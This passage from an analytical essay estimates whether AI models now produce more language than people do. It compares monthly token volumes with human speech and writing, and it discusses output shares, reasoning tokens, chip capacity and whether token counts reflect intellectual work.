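With Thompson's inputs, the denominator, human language production, is 8.3 billion people × 480,000 words a month × 1.33 tokens per word, or 5.3 quadrillion tokens. This is the high estimate, but it is close to the central estimate of 4.3 quadrillion once that estimate includes the extra tokens that other languages need. The table compares the high estimate with Google's total, Exponential View's world estimate and the Chinese count for June 2026, which TechNode reports as more than 500 trillion tokens a day.

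| Volume | Tokens processed per month | Ratio if everything counts (100%) | Ratio at 25% output | Ratio at 11% output | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 60% | 15% | 7% | Over 100% |
| World estimate, cited May 2026 | 13.3 quadrillion | 251% | 63% | 28% | 40% |
| China, June 2026 | 15 quadrillion | 283% | 71% | 31% | 35% |

Google alone can't have produced more language than people did in May 2026, because its volume would be too small even if every token were output. For China and the world, the answer depends on what share of tokens are output. At the 6% average in OpenRouter's traffic, the world estimate falls to about 15% of human production. Lowering the estimate of human production from 5.3 quadrillion to the central 4.3 quadrillion raises every ratio by about a quarter, while lowering the output share from 25% to 6% cuts the ratios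 by three quarters.

### The break-even share

At 13.3 quadrillion tokens processed a month, models would have to write 40% of them, or two for every three they read, to match the human total. This break-even share is the human total divided by the tokens processed. Output made up 37% of the tokens in the GDELT Project's television run, but the share in typical traffic is far lower.

The world volume is also uncertain. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicts 24-fold growth to 120 quadrillion tokens a month by 2030, which implies about 5 quadrillion a month in 2026. The 2026 figure is too low, because Google's May total and China's March count already add up to 7.4 quadrillion. In *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts*, the investment analyst Beth Kindig (2026) estimated the world volume at 9 to 11 quadrillion in July (300 to 370 trillion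 a day), which is less than the June count for China alone. If the June count is right, China and Google together processed about 18 quadrillion a month in mid-2026, with little overlap because Google offers few of its services in China. The break-even share for the two together would be 29%.

Thompson's June forecast is most plausible if output made up 25% of the tokens processed. In that case, the 18 quadrillion tokens that China and Google processed included about 4.6 quadrillion of output, or 86% of the forecast. To reach the forecast, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others would together have had to process another 3 quadrillion tokens, which is possible. But output shares of 6 to 11% have better support, and at those shares China and Google generated only 1.1 to 2 quadrillion tokens, or 21 to 38% of the forecast. The forecast was therefore probably wrong, although nobody can rule it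 out without knowing the real output share.

Six months later the result is closer. Amir (2026), in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, put world volume in November at five billion tokens a second, or 13 quadrillion a month. Epoch AI had used the same rate in May for Exponential View's estimate, so the figure is probably out of date. Google's API traffic doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026. If the 18 quadrillion also doubled by December, world volume is now about 36 quadrillion a month and the break-even share is 15%. If it instead grew at a tenfold annual rate, the volume is about 58 quadrillion and the break-even share is 9%. On these numbers, AI output is probably still below human production, but it could already have passed it.

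The break-even share will keep falling if volumes grow as forecast. It would be about 4% at the 120 quadrillion tokens a month that Goldman Sachs forecasts. Amir reports a much higher forecast for 2030 of 317 billion tokens a second, or 822 quadrillion a month, which would lower the break-even share to 0.6%. People would then still produce more language than AI only if nearly all AI traffic came to resemble long agent sessions, in which models process over a hundred input tokens for each token they generate.

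Because token volumes are growing fast, the output share also affects the date of a crossover less than it affects the ratio. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) puts ByteDance's Doubao at more than 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month (180 trillion a day) in the first half of 2026. If that volume grew tenfold a year from mid-2026, Doubao's output would pass 5.3 quadrillion tokens a month in February 2027 at an output share of 25%, close to Thompson's date for a single company. At 6%, about a quarter of that share, it would do so about seven months later, in September 2027.

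The result is clearer for writing alone, where AI already produces more than people do. If each person writes 300 words a day, people write about 100 trillion tokens a month. Google's models generated twice that in May 2026, even if only 6% of the tokens they processed were output, and all the world's models together generated about eight times as much as people write. Removing half of the world's AI output as hidden reasoning would still leave four times the human amount. People produce more language than AI only when speech is included.

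### Whether both sides count the same activity

Counting everything that models process puts AI far ahead, but that comparison includes what models read and leaves out what people read and hear. The next table uses the earlier estimates of words heard and media use to add human intake to the 5.3 quadrillion tokens that people produce. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) also estimates that an avid reader who finishes a book a week reads about 5 million words a year, roughly as many as a person hears.

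| What counts for people | Human total per month | World AI volume of 13.3 quadrillion, relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking and writing | 5.3 quadrillion | 251% |
| Also listening | 9.8 quadrillion | 136% |
| Also reading, if everyone read a book a week | 14.3 quadrillion | 93% |
| Speaking, writing, listening, and media at the American level of 2008 | 42.8 quadrillion | 31% |

The last row is too high for the world as a whole, because it includes televisions playing in the background and because most people in 2008 had less access to media than Americans did. Even so, AI's lead over people in the amount of language handled is much smaller than the 251% figure suggests, and AI may not lead at all. The AI total also counts the same text many times, because chat software resends earlier messages.

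Hidden reasoning creates a similar mismatch on the output side. In the GDELT run, just over half the output was reasoning. According to Kindig, reasoning models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from almost none at the start of 2025 to around 60% near the end, so the effect could be large. A consistent comparison either leaves out reasoning tokens or includes them and adds people's inner speech. If output is 11% of tokens, the world estimate is 28% of human production. If half of that output is reasoning, leaving it out reduces the estimate to 14%, while keeping it and adding an hour of inner speech a day for everyone gives 18%.

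Much of the remaining output has no human reader either. Azeem Azhar, the founder of Exponential View, describes a day when his AI agent and its sub-agents used about 100 million tokens and produced 83,302 words. Those words equal about 111,000 tokens, or 0.1% of the tokens used, but they are still more than six times what the average person says and writes in a day. Runloop expects most AI text to go to other AI systems, since people can't read as fast as models write.

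It would be unfair to exclude AI output for being repetitive or trivial while counting human small talk. People also repeat themselves, and hardly anyone records what they say. When a journalist asked Pfeifer about the quality of people's words for The Tyee's *Talking Less Scrolling More* (2026), she replied that her team's data contain only the estimated number of words, not their content. A better objection is that most speech reaches at least one listener, while an agent's intermediate notes may reach nobody. Unread tokens belong in a measure of how much AI produces, but not in a measure of how much of the language people encounter comes from AI.

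Counting images, sound and video is harder to justify in a comparison of language. If they count for AI, sight should count for people, and the result is absurd. The blogger mithils3, in *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, estimates that human eyes take in the equivalent of 1.9 million tokens a second. At that rate, all the tokens Google processed in May 2026 would equal what about 650 people see in the same month.

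### What the chips could produce

Epoch AI's estimate of chip capacity provides a check that doesn't depend on reported token volumes. It assumes that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in use at the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model from China. Calculation speed mainly limits such a system while the model reads its input, and the speed of moving data from memory mainly limits it while the model writes. Software can overlap the two kinds of work, so the slower one determines the overall speed. Epoch AI calculated both limits and corrected the result using 111 benchmark runs of a closely related model. It estimated that a rack of 72 GB200 chips would produce about 400,000 output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input.

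| Input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens | Output per second, all chips | Output per month | Relative to human production of 5.3 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 52 quadrillion | 10 times |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 16 quadrillion | 3 times |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 1.3 quadrillion | One quarter |

By the end of 2025, these chips could have produced more language than people if they had mostly handled short or medium-length requests, but far less if they had handled only long agent sessions. Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, which would bring the lowest figure to 4.4 quadrillion tokens a month by the end of 2026, not counting older chips or those from other makers. Using smaller models would raise all three figures, and any time spent training new models would lower them.

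The estimate is of how much the chips could generate, not how much they do. At eight input tokens for each output token, the world estimate of 13.3 quadrillion tokens processed includes about 1.5 quadrillion tokens of output, only 3% of what the chips could generate from such requests. Electricity would also allow much more output. Chicago Booth describes a calculation in which the energy allocated to AI in the United States in 2028 could support about 2,200 queries of 100 tokens per person per day, or 220,000 tokens. This is about 13 times what the average person says and writes.

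### From language to thought and work

Altman called the comparison silly in some ways, but he thought it gave a sense of how much of the world's intellectual work human brains and AI each do. Runloop concludes more narrowly that a crossover would make machines the primary producers of language on Earth, which is true almost by definition if output tokens count as language. Altman's inference also assumes that a token from a model represents about as much thinking as a token from a person.

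The amount of language that people or models produce is unlikely to be proportional to the intellectual work they do. People do much of their thinking without saying or writing anything, and much of what they say takes little thought. Models vary enormously in how many tokens they use for the same request. Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many per request as its predecessor, which does not mean it did 17 times as much intellectual work. In TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026), the Stanford professor Christopher Potts discusses "tokenflation", the possibility that token use is growing faster than the measurable value it produces. Token counts can also understate a model's work, since a better model may solve a problem in fewer tokens.

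Similarly, AI could be far ahead of people in tokens while doing a small fraction of the work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes tracking whether future AI systems can do the equivalent of a human workday with between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens. If a workday took 2 million tokens, the world estimate of 13.3 quadrillion tokens a month would cover about 220 million workdays each day, equivalent to 6% of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. At 20 million tokens, it would cover 0.6%. Yet the same monthly volume is two and a half times human language production if all the tokens AI processes are counted.

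Data on where businesses use tokens would be better evidence of AI's share of work than any world total. But according to Stocker, in *Closing the Token Gap*, nobody, including the companies that sell tokens, knows how spending on them is distributed across industries.
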